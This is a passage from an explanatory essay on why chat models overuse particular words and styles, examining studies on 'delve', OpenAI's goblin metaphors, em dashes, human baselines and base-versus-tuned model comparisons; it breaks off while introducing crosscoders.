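Single words are clearer examples than length or tone because anyone can count them. In biomedical abstracts on PubMed, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores", with similar jumps in use that had no obvious scientific reason. ChatGPT-3.5 also used these words more than human authors did when writing abstracts.

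Juzek and Ward first looked for the source among writers. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so a model that simply reproduced the frequencies of such text would not overuse them. They also examined a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigeria or other countries where AI companies hire raters. In a collection of regional varieties of English, they found none in which the words were especially common, though most of the samples had only about a million words. However, almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the increase began with human writers, even if they don't account for its size.

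They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, and found no significant preference overall. Participants did dislike abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because by then they associated it with AI. The materials were also poor, as the researchers acknowledge. They had told ChatGPT to work particular words into each abstract, and an abstract that has to include "surpasses" will read badly if the word doesn't fit the study's findings.

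In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and compared the continuations. One was the base model, and developers had trained the other to follow instructions and preferences. The trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more frequent in its continuations than in the abstracts' real second halves.

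For the rater experiment, the researchers had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They picked 30 pairs that matched in length but differed as much as possible in their use of the favoured words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that often does this rating. After they excluded inattentive participants and hasty answers, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

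The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every choice as independent, though each participant made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the test they report from it compares the rate with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which puts the true rate between 49% and 56%. The best guess is a slight preference, but there may be none.

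The result also varied by word. People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The experiment did not directly test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing it or another of the notorious words.

A preference this slight seems too weak to make a word 29 times more common by itself. Choosing one version 52.4% of the time corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. In one of their training runs, Zhang and colleagues used a penalty that amounts to β = 10, at which the reweighting formula would make a rare word about 2.6 times as common. A 29-fold increase would take a β of about 35, even if the whole advantage of an abstract full of favoured words came from a single word. So if raters are the source, a later step must have enlarged their preference, such as a reward model that exaggerates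 it or several rounds of training. Other stages of training may also have contributed, since the two Llama models differ in more than preference training.

Models overuse particular words well beyond scientific writing and English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports 16 uses of "emphasize" in human English text and 5,180 in model English text. In *Antislop* (2025), "flickered" is among the most over-represented words for 98.5% of 67 models. These counts show that human writers use the words less often than models do, but they can't separate the influence of raters from that of reward models.

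### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and describes the reward behind the habit.

After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

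The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. One, called Nerdy, was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

OpenAI next compared outputs from the training runs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison is close to the test of changing one feature at a time, but the outputs were separate attempts and could have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI meant to reward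 playfulness.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of the creatures increased under that instruction during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The reweighting formula leaves out this kind of spread from one prompt to another.

The habit also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for training later models. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures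 more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool.

Given this history, the source of the habit depends on the model. The reward encouraged it in the earlier models. GPT-5.5 could also have learned it by imitating examples that earlier models wrote. OpenAI does not report whether human judges also liked the creature metaphors, so we cannot tell from its account whether the raters were biased or the reward model was wrong. Ordinary human usage is an unlikely explanation because, as OpenAI points out, a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

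People have blamed gremlins for mechanical faults for generations, and a person could have written any of these goblin metaphors, so their form isn't new. The models used them more often than in their own earlier output, though OpenAI gives no figure for how often people mention goblins in similar writing. It is unclear whether the metaphors are more extreme than a person's would be, because OpenAI published only how common the words were, not how many creatures turned up in a single answer or how elaborate the metaphors became. The best case for novelty is the setting, since a playful mentor might reasonably bring up a goblin, but the habit carried over to people who had never asked for one.

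## Choosing the human writing to compare with

OpenAI measured the increase in its models' mentions of goblins against its own earlier models. A claim that a model mentions goblins more than people do should specify which people. A *human baseline* is the body of human writing that researchers compare a model's habit with, and switching baselines can make a habit that seemed new look familiar.

Whether a model's habit looks like an exaggerated human tendency or something new depends on who wrote the comparison text, for what situation, with what incentives, and when. A model that opens one reply in twenty with "Great question!" looks bizarre next to an encyclopedia but may look restrained next to podcast guests. A tutor who depends on good reviews probably says it more often than a salaried teacher, and some tutors say it to everyone. If the comparison text dates from 2026, a chat model may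 have written some of it.

### Continuing the same text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared how models and people continued the same texts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each from academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave a model the first passage, told it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. After they dropped the texts for which a model refused or wrote something unusable, 8,290 remained.

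The researchers measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to tell varieties of English apart, from word length to hedges such as "almost". GPT-4o used present participial clauses, like the end of "She closed the door, leaving the room dark", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"), at 2.1 times the human rate. The Llama base models wrote much more like people than the versions trained to follow instructions did.

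GPT-4o overused some individual words far more, with "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" still appeared in only 23% of GPT-4o's passages, and its multiple is so large mainly because people hardly ever use the word. Reinhart and colleagues add that many of these words are unremarkable in fiction but stand out in an academic article or a newspaper, so the habit is new in where the words appear as well as in how often.

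*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), which reused the collection behind this baseline, lists the fiction as public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Many of these are probably a century old or more, so some of the gap in fiction could come from changes in English, although the models were given a sample of the older style. Continuing a text is also an unusual task for a chat model, which mostly answers questions. A habit that persists after 500 words of contrary example must be fairly strong, but these multiples don't show how often a person would use the same constructions when replying to a user.

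### Matching the register

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object to continuation tests for another reason. The human passage in the prompt already contains the patterns of its register, so a model can continue them. Their prompts described the writing situation instead. For a news story, for example, the model received a one-sentence summary and an instruction to write the beginning of an article for a British newspaper, and had to work out what kind of language would fit.

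They covered five registers: recorded conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and BBC news. All the human text predated ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters wrote the counterparts.

The researchers counted 67 of Biber's features in each text and compared the distribution of these counts in human texts with the distribution in each model's texts. They measured the distance between the two using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it picks up differences in spread and in how features combine as well as in averages. To find out how much distance arises by chance, they repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts from the same register and compared them. In every register, every model was further from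 the human texts than the human samples were from each other. Putting up to three human examples in the prompt sometimes reduced the distance, but never enough to bring a model into the human range.

This test is strict because two random samples of BBC articles are about as alike as two collections of human writing can be. Articles from another news outlet might also fail it. If a model's text fails, it differs from these BBC articles, but some other group of people might still write that way.

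Matching the register is still useful. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic papers and wikiHow articles, so a single ranking of models by how human they sound would mislead. A simple classifier could also tell human from model text more accurately within one register (92–99%) than across all five together (88%). This is probably because noun-heavy prose suggests a model in conversation but is normal in an academic paper, so it is a weaker clue when the registers are pooled.

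The comparison also shows which differences hold across registers. Present participial clauses and nominalizations were more common in model text in every register, except in the Qwen models' stories, so a poor choice of register can't explain them. Other differences were limited to particular registers. For example, all the models overused split infinitives in academic writing.

Human and model texts in the same register can still come from different tasks. The human conversations were transcripts of real talk, whereas the models were told to *write* a conversation. A person given the same instructions would probably leave out most of the false starts and interruptions, so their dialogue would differ from the transcripts too. All the models wrote conversations that were less involved and more informational than real talk, but without dialogue written by people, we can't tell how much of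 that difference is specific to models.

The gap between people and models also varies widely by register. Abbas used an automatic measure of stylistic similarity to guess which of two continuations the original author had written. The guesses were right for all 100 podcast transcripts but for only 55% of 100 academic articles, where chance would give 50%.

### People who write for approval

Preference training rewards a model for winning a comparison between two answers to a stranger's question, and none of these baselines comes from people trying to do that. A BBC journalist wants readers, and a Reddit storyteller wants upvotes. It seems fairer to compare a chat model with people who are also writing to win approval, just as we would judge the boasting in a cover letter against other cover letters rather than diaries.

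The choice of human writing can greatly change the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people compliment the question in 10% of their ordinary replies, and in 60% when they know a rater will choose the best reply. A chat model does it in 65% of its replies. The model's rate is 6.5 times the rate in ordinary human replies, but only 1.08 times the rate when people write for a rater. Writing for a rater therefore accounts for 50 of the 55 percentage points between ordinary human replies and the model's.

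Both multiples are correct, but they have different uses. Users will get 6.5 times as much praise from the model as from an ordinary person. The multiple of 1.08 is the relevant one for judging whether training found a strategy that people would not have used.

Some evidence suggests that people do change their writing in this way. Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let users offer between $2 and $200 for an answer from an approved researcher, whom they could then rate and tip. *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* (Edelman, 2004) analysed more than 40,000 of the site's questions and answers. Longer answers received slightly higher ratings, and an extra 1,000 characters was associated with about 12 cents more in tips. As researchers gained experience, they wrote longer answers and included more links. This pattern held even within each researcher's first ten answers, and Edelman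 concludes that researchers were adjusting to what askers liked.

This looks like a small human version of training on reward, but the effects were tiny. An extra 1,000 characters raised the chance of a rating of 4 or more by less than a tenth of a percentage point, partly because 97% of rated answers already scored that high. Longer answers may also have contained more information, in which case the askers were rewarding the information rather than the length.

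In *Knowledge Market Design* (2008), Chen, Ho and Kim took 100 real questions that people had sent to an online library and posted them on the same site, Google Answers, at different prices. A higher price bought a significantly longer answer but not a better one, which makes this the most suggestive human result for verbosity. However, the researchers who answered knew the price in advance, so they may have written more to show that they had earned it, which isn't quite the same as writing to win a comparison. The paper also cites a field experiment by Harper and others in which higher payment did bring better answers, and work on Yahoo! Answers, where nobody paid, in which length alone predicted the asker's choice of best answer with about 62% accuracy.

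*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* directly compares people and models writing for the same purpose. It reports that the models' persuasive messages averaged 237 words and people's averaged 200, with no significant difference in sentence length. The models wrote about 19% more, which is not far beyond what people wrote. But this is only a partial match, because people and models with the same purpose may still be rewarded for different things.

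One objection to a baseline like this is that no habit could ever count as new, because people will do almost anything for pay. The objection has some merit. As we saw, one leading reward model often favours redundant spaces. If we paid people according to that model's score and gave them enough attempts, some of them would start adding spaces too.

The remedy is to define the incentive narrowly. The writers should get a modest bonus for pleasing the same human raters whose choices trained the model, and they should never see a reward model's score. Stray spaces would then probably count as a new artifact, since few writers would expect a reader to prefer them. Finding a human counterpart for a habit does not excuse it, since the exaggerations that advertisers write for money are still misleading.

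I think this reply keeps the baseline from being empty, but the match is still imperfect because a model may be trained on tens of thousands of scored responses, while a paid writer gets feedback on perhaps a few dozen. If people under moderate pressure develop the same habit as the model, that is good evidence that the strategy is human, but if they don't, they may just have had less practice.

### What an average hides

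A model can match people on average while treating particular groups differently. Suppose people praise the question in 60% of replies to nervous beginners and never in replies to experts, and they write equally often to both, so their average is 30%. A model that praises 30% of questions from each group has the same average, but it flatters experts, which these people never do, and encourages beginners half as often.

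The same problem appears in real data on sentence length in news writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. In the 2025 articles, human sentences averaged about 22 tokens, and the newer models' sentences averaged 26 to 30. That length is normal for a newspaper, and a journalist could have written any one of the long sentences. But only 1–4% of the models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 32% of the journalists'.

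The prompt may explain part of this, because it told the newer models to write one paragraph of several sentences and suggested two or three. Gude and colleagues compared them with older base models that had just continued the text, and 35–39% of the older models' sentences were short. The two groups differed in both instructions and training, so this comparison can't separate the effects.

Nieth and colleagues also found that models varied less than people in four of the five registers studied, but more in conversation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats text that is much more uniform than human text as a failure to match it. It divides the average gap between model and human text by a measure of how much two consecutive passages of human text normally differ.

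Averages over many writers have a similar weakness, because people write so differently. According to Gude and colleagues, an earlier study of news text found that human writers differed more from each other than any of them did from a language model, and that the models wrote like an average journalist. A participial clause rate of 5.3 times the human average could therefore fall within the range of individual authors. The share of writers who reach the model's rate would be more informative than the average alone.

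The difference also remains when we compare a model with one author at a time. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, and each model's imitations formed a separate cluster. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional plot made with a technique that can exaggerate the separation between groups, so I wouldn't read much into how far apart the clusters look.

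### Text written since late 2022

Recent writing published under human names is a less reliable baseline because some of it comes from models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared more than 20,000 language-processing papers from 2020–2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Of the nearly 72,000 content words shared by both periods, 13% changed significantly in frequency.

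Many of these changes have nothing to do with chat models' style. "Prompt" became more common because researchers started writing about prompts. But plain words such as "use" and "good" also became less common relative to words like "utilize" and "comprehensive". To find out whether models were responsible, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using the kinds of requests their colleagues reported making. The edited passages showed some of the same shifts, so model use is a likely cause. Researchers may also have picked up the style from reading so much of it, a possibility that Miletić and Falk raise but don't rule out.

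The change extends beyond academic papers. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in linguistic complexity across online platforms dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use of models continued to predict lower variation. This is a correlation, but in the paper's experiments, having models polish or rephrase human texts also made the texts more alike.

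Even light editing by a model substantially changes a person's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model's help had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. When the model made only minimal edits, it still cut pronouns by 31–56%. Someone who drafts an essay and has a model tidy it up may sincerely consider the result their own writing, so asking people whether they wrote a text isn't enough to keep model-edited writing out of the human baseline.

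Contamination moves the baseline towards the model's own rate, which makes the model's habits look more human than they are. In the invented example, people complimented the question in 10% of ordinary replies and the model did so in 65%. If the model wrote a fifth of the supposedly human replies, the measured baseline would be 21%, and the model would appear to compliment the question 3.1 times as often as people instead of 6.5 times. Juzek and Ward tracked a real case, the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts. A model that used the word as often as abstracts from 2024 would look ordinary next to them, but it would be using the word about 68 times as often as abstracts from 2020.

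News may be less affected. Gude and colleagues found that grammatical variety and the share of short sentences in *New York Times* writing barely changed between their two samples. However, their earlier sample begins in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The comparison suggests that little changed over the following year and a half, but it doesn't cover the months before.

Using only older text avoids the problem but can unfairly penalize a model for writing about things that people didn't discuss in 2019. Older text is probably most useful as a check on new writing that people produce under supervision.

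### A study that could settle a case

Suppose the dispute is whether a chat model's habit of complimenting questions is human. Researchers could take 300 prompts from real conversations, in several registers, and collect five answers to each from the model and five from each of two groups of paid writers. They would assign the writers to groups at random and have them work under supervision, without AI tools. One group would earn a flat fee. The other would earn the same fee plus a bonus whenever raters preferred its answer to a competitor's, and would see the results after each round. The same raters would judge all the answers without knowing where they came from.

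The flat-fee group is the ordinary baseline, and the bonus group is the baseline matched on incentive. Random assignment matters because people who choose to write for ratings may already be more inclined to flatter.

The researchers would also have to set their thresholds before seeing any data. They might count the habit as human if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between the model and the bonus group lies within 10 percentage points of zero, and as new in rate if the whole interval lies above 10. Any other result would leave the case open. With 1,500 answers from each source and rates of 60% and 65%, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the habit would count as human. With only 200 answers from each, it would run from about −4.5 to 14.5 and leave the case open. A real study would need more answers than these calculations suggest, because answers by the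 same writer tend to be alike. It should also apply the rule within each register, because the overall averages could match even when the rates within registers differ, as in the example about beginners and experts.

The Google Answers archive would be a good older sample to compare the new writing with. Its researchers wrote for money, ratings and tips, and the site closed long before chat models existed. If the new writers complimented questions far more often than those researchers did, manners may have changed, or some of the new writers may have found a way to use a chatbot.

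Length would need extra care because writing more takes a person time but takes a model almost none, so people might write less than the model even if approval influenced both equally. The difference in length between the flat-fee and bonus groups would therefore be more informative than either group's average. Practice also matters, so if the bonus group's compliments were still increasing in the final round, it would be too early to call the model's higher rate a new product of optimization.

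Parts of this study have already been done. Chen and colleagues varied what people earned for answering questions, but did not compare those people with a model. Nieth and colleagues matched the register and used older text, but their human writers weren't competing for a rater's approval. It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole study.

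## Comparing a model before and after preference training

A second kind of baseline is the base model that the chat model was trained from. Researchers who compare the two don't have to decide whether podcast guests or encyclopedias make the fairer human comparison. The two models share an architecture and pretraining text, so if the chat model opens far more answers with "Great question!", something in the later training caused the increase.

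The drawback of this comparison is that a base model's habits can differ from people's. Suppose people praise the question in 10% of answers, the base model in 3%, and the chat model in 9%. Training has tripled the habit and made the model more like people. If the base model's rate were 20% and the chat model's 30%, training would have amplified a habit that the base model already showed more often than people do. The comparison shows whether training increased or reduced a habit, but a human baseline is also needed to tell whether an increased habit was a human tendency.

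### What changes besides the preferences

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model measures the combined effect of training on demonstrations and training on preferences. Suppose lists appear in 5% of a base model's answers, in 40% after demonstration training and in 45% after preference training. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might credit preference training with the whole ninefold increase, when it added five percentage points. The reweighting formula covers only preference training. Researchers can test the intermediate version of some open models, such as OLMo 2, but most of the comparisons below use only the base and chat models.

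Base models also need different prompts. They may not answer a bare question, so researchers present it as part of a forum thread, an interview transcript or a half-finished article. Each format has its own conventions, so how often a base model gives praise depends on the format. For example, "Great question!" is more likely in an interview than on a forum. This may be part of why researchers disagree about how much base models flatter.

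The third weakness is that recent base models were trained on web text that includes chatbot output, which also makes recent "human" writing a poor baseline. A base model might open with "Great question!" because it learned the phrase from ChatGPT's answers on the web. The habit would then appear before preference training, and researchers could mistake it for something learned from people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of chatbot text and likens it to steel made before atomic tests contaminated the supply.

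### Continuing the same opening

That benchmark gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from a collection of British English, then compared their continuations with the originals on six of Biber's dimensions. One dimension runs from involved, conversational language to informational prose, and another from narrative to non-narrative. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall, and its average shift from them was comparable to the difference between the first and second halves of the originals. Davinci-002 did especially well on the dimension that separates references to a shared situation ("over there", "yesterday") from references that the text spells out, while most of the other models spelled out too much.

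This agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found for smaller Llama models, but the base and tuned models received different prompts. The base models continued the text. The tuned models were told to match its style and write at least 5,000 words, because without an instruction they tended to summarize or evaluate the passage. Instructions also had a large effect on style in the benchmark. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023, its style resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own style under the short prompt. The researchers could hardly compare base and tuned models in Czech, because most base models repeated fragments or switched to English.

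Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, controlled for more of this. They gave base and tuned models the same human-written openings from news, fiction, college essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, so their results can't reflect verbosity. They measured the length of the stretches in each continuation that also appeared word for word in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations overlapped most with this collection, base continuations less and tuned continuations least.

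In the same study, researchers ran the texts through programs that detect AI writing. The most accurate one, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the tuned continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. The gap is strong evidence that tuning adds a recognizable style, but weaker evidence that base models write like people, because a detector trained mostly on chat models' output could miss other kinds of machine text. Base models also produce a good deal of incoherent text, which the researchers had filtered out with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 9.2% applies only to the continuations that passed the filter.

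### Stories that follow too easily

Model writing differs from human writing in some ways before any tuning. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave models the opening of a published story, had them write the next sentence, and compared it with the author's. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and from a collection written in workshops for skilled writers.

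One measure was surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. The other was how much more probable the new sentence is after the preceding story than on its own. A high value means the sentence follows closely from what came before. The table gives results for five of the eleven model pairs on the *New Yorker* stories. The surprisal figures divide the author's average by the model's, and the last two columns show how much more the model's sentence depended on context than the author's did.

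| Model | Surprisal ratio, base | Surprisal ratio, tuned | Context gap, base | Context gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Tuning widened the surprisal gap between models and professional writers in every pair except Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Larger models sometimes changed less. In OLMo 2, the ratio rose by 38% in the 7B model and by 8% in the 32B model.

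But each model scored its own sentences as well as the author's, and a model usually assigns high probability to sentences it generated. When Sui used a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to score sentences from four of the tuned models, the surprisal ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. The context gap held up somewhat better, though on the *New Yorker* stories it fell from between 1.56 and 2.20 to between 0.42 and 0.62. Llama was not used to score the base models' sentences, so the evidence for the widening comes only from self-scoring. That evidence shows that tuned models are more certain of their own next word. Whether another reader would find the tuned stories more predictable than the base ones is untested.

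The context gap, which Sui considers the better evidence, also changed less uniformly with tuning. It widened in seven of the eleven pairs, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one.

Sui suggests that the KL penalty is one cause because it pushes models towards safe completions. That seems doubtful, since the penalty keeps a trained model near its starting model, and Sui's figures show that the models were mostly closer to the writers before tuning. A stronger penalty might therefore have kept the gap smaller. Sui leaves experiments that separate the stages of training to future work.

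If the widening also appears with an outside scorer, neither reading of these habits will explain it easily. The base models already depended on context more than the writers did, so tuning would be amplifying an existing difference between models and people.

### Em dashes that disappeared

Heavy use of the em dash, one of the best-known signs of AI writing, looks like a simple case of amplification. In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays on everyday topics. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, but they ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one human writer used far more than GPT-4.1 did. Freeburg proposes that models learn a tendency to use dashes from web text full of Markdown, a formatting code that uses hyphens for lists and dividers, and that later training amplifies it.

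In the study's only before-and-after test, however, em dash use fell after tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The tuned version used none in 9,241 words.

The difference rests on only four em dashes. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would be in the base model's text about 5% of the time, and more often if a single essay contained several. The tuned model's rate of zero is better supported than the base model's 0.49 per 1,000 words, because tuned Llama models in Freeburg's other runs wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash. The base model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 per 1,000 words. Even the top of that range is well below the human average, so training seems to have removed a mark that the base model already underused.

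This contradicts the idea that preference training just amplifies whatever people do, but it is consistent with the reweighting formula if responses with dashes tended to score lower. Freeburg accepts that the proposed explanation is hard to test, because it holds that later training amplified the tendency in models that use many dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. A better test would use a family whose chat models use many dashes, but the developers of the most likely candidates don't publish the base versions. The study also uses "RLHF" to mean all training after pretraining, so it can't show whether demonstrations or preferences removed Llama's dashes.

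Formatting fell too, from 28 headings, bullets and similar features in the base essays to 5 in the tuned ones. I put less weight on that result because the same tuned model used such features about three and a half times as often in another run.

### Models that have read only old text

A model trained only on old text avoids one of these problems because it can't have learned a chatbot's habits from the web. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

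To make a conversational version of Talkie, its developers first trained it on demonstrations from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's responses to new prompts and trained on those preferences using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. On prompts held out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of fine-tuning used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

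They add that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters "emerged from RL speaking in listicles". Listicles are articles written as lists, and they are common on the web.

If the description is accurate, a model can take up this format without having read much of the web that made it popular. That is evidence against the idea that chat models write lists only because their pretraining text was full of them. It is weak evidence on whether reward can create a habit from nothing. The judge was a modern chat model, so its preferences may have passed modern taste on to Talkie. Old manuals also contain lists, and cookbooks are largely made of them, so after the demonstrations Talkie may already have been writing lists often enough for selection to favor them. Levine and colleagues give no count of lists before or after, and they present the remark as an example of modern influence. Their filtering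 was also imperfect, since the 7-billion-parameter version knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

Talkie identified period prose almost as well after training as before. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gave a higher probability to authentic answers from texts of 1831–1930 than to false or anachronistic alternatives. On questions that call for a short passage suited to a particular writer and date, Talkie's base version was right 24.9% of the time and its conversational version 23.8%. A similar model trained on web text was right 13.6% of the time. But the test only measures how probable Talkie rates each passage, and a model that ranks period prose highly could still answer users in lists.

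Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used an earlier cutoff and tried harder to keep modern style out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they describe TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion parameters trained on English from 1700 to 1913. For its demonstrations, a program discarded any response that used words from outside a particular historical passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". They used 1,000 examples for one version and 287,860 for another, and neither version had any preference training.

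The rule controls vocabulary much better than arrangement, since someone could build a modern bulleted list out of words from a 1905 gardening book. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the 1,000 examples, and a language model chose which examples to keep, so a modern judge still had some influence. This selection resembles best-of-n, applied to the training data instead of the answers. Some later text also entered the pretraining collection, because library records may date a long-running journal by its first year. As a result, a model meant to stop at 1913 has information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Even so, TypewriterLM would be a cleaner starting point for an experiment with reward than a model trained on conversations with Claude.

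### One reward for two models

Talkie already has the counterpart that such an experiment needs. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, talkie-lm offers a second base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. Researchers could train both models with the same reward.

Researchers would give both models the same demonstrations from old books, leave out the conversations with Claude, and record how often each model uses lists, praises the question or hedges. They would then train both with the same judge, prompts, penalty and number of rounds, and measure again. A third pair of runs could use a judge that Levine and colleagues hope to build, trained only on old text. If lists become more common under the modern judge but not under the old-text judge, the modern judge's preferences are the more likely source of the increase.

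The final rates would be misleading by themselves. Suppose 2% of Talkie's answers and 10% of the web-trained model's contain lists before preference training, and that lists have an advantage of 3 in β × reward for both. The formula multiplies the odds of a list by about 20 in each case, which raises Talkie's rate to 29% and the web-trained model's to 69%. The reward had the same effect on both, but someone comparing only the final rates could easily conclude that web text made the second model more responsive. Comparing the change in odds avoids this mistake.

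If Talkie and its twin both developed a habit that never appears in English before 1931, researchers could search Talkie's training text to confirm that the habit didn't come from there. No one can do this convincingly with an ordinary chat model. However, scanning errors make Talkie's training text noisier, and a modern judge might penalize its old-fashioned prose for reasons unrelated to lists. A run with random rewards would also help, since any habit that grows in that run comes from the training procedure rather than anyone's preferences.

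### Looking inside the model

Another approach compares the two models' choices one token at a time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. For Llama 2 7B, about 78% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and about 92% were among its top three. Most of the others were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings. Anand and colleagues cite the same work as showing that prompting alone can recover much of a tuned model's surface behaviour from its base model.

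These figures are good evidence that tuning changes little of a model's language, but they make the two models look more alike than their answers are. At each step, the base model is given everything the chat model has already written. Once an answer has begun "That depends on several factors", a base model will readily continue with a list of factors, though it might never have begun that way. Small differences at individual tokens also compound over a whole answer. If 8% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are outside the base model's top three, that makes 16 tokens, and if the base model gave each a probability of one in a hundred, their combined probability would be 10⁻³². A difference in length can be almost invisible in these figures, because a model that writes three extra paragraphs may depart from its base model only at the few points where the base model would have stopped.

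Crosscoders compare the models' internal activity, the numbers each model computes as it processes a token. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features that reconstructs this activity in both models. Each feature has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. If the base direction shrinks to nearly zero, the feature seems to exist only after chat training.

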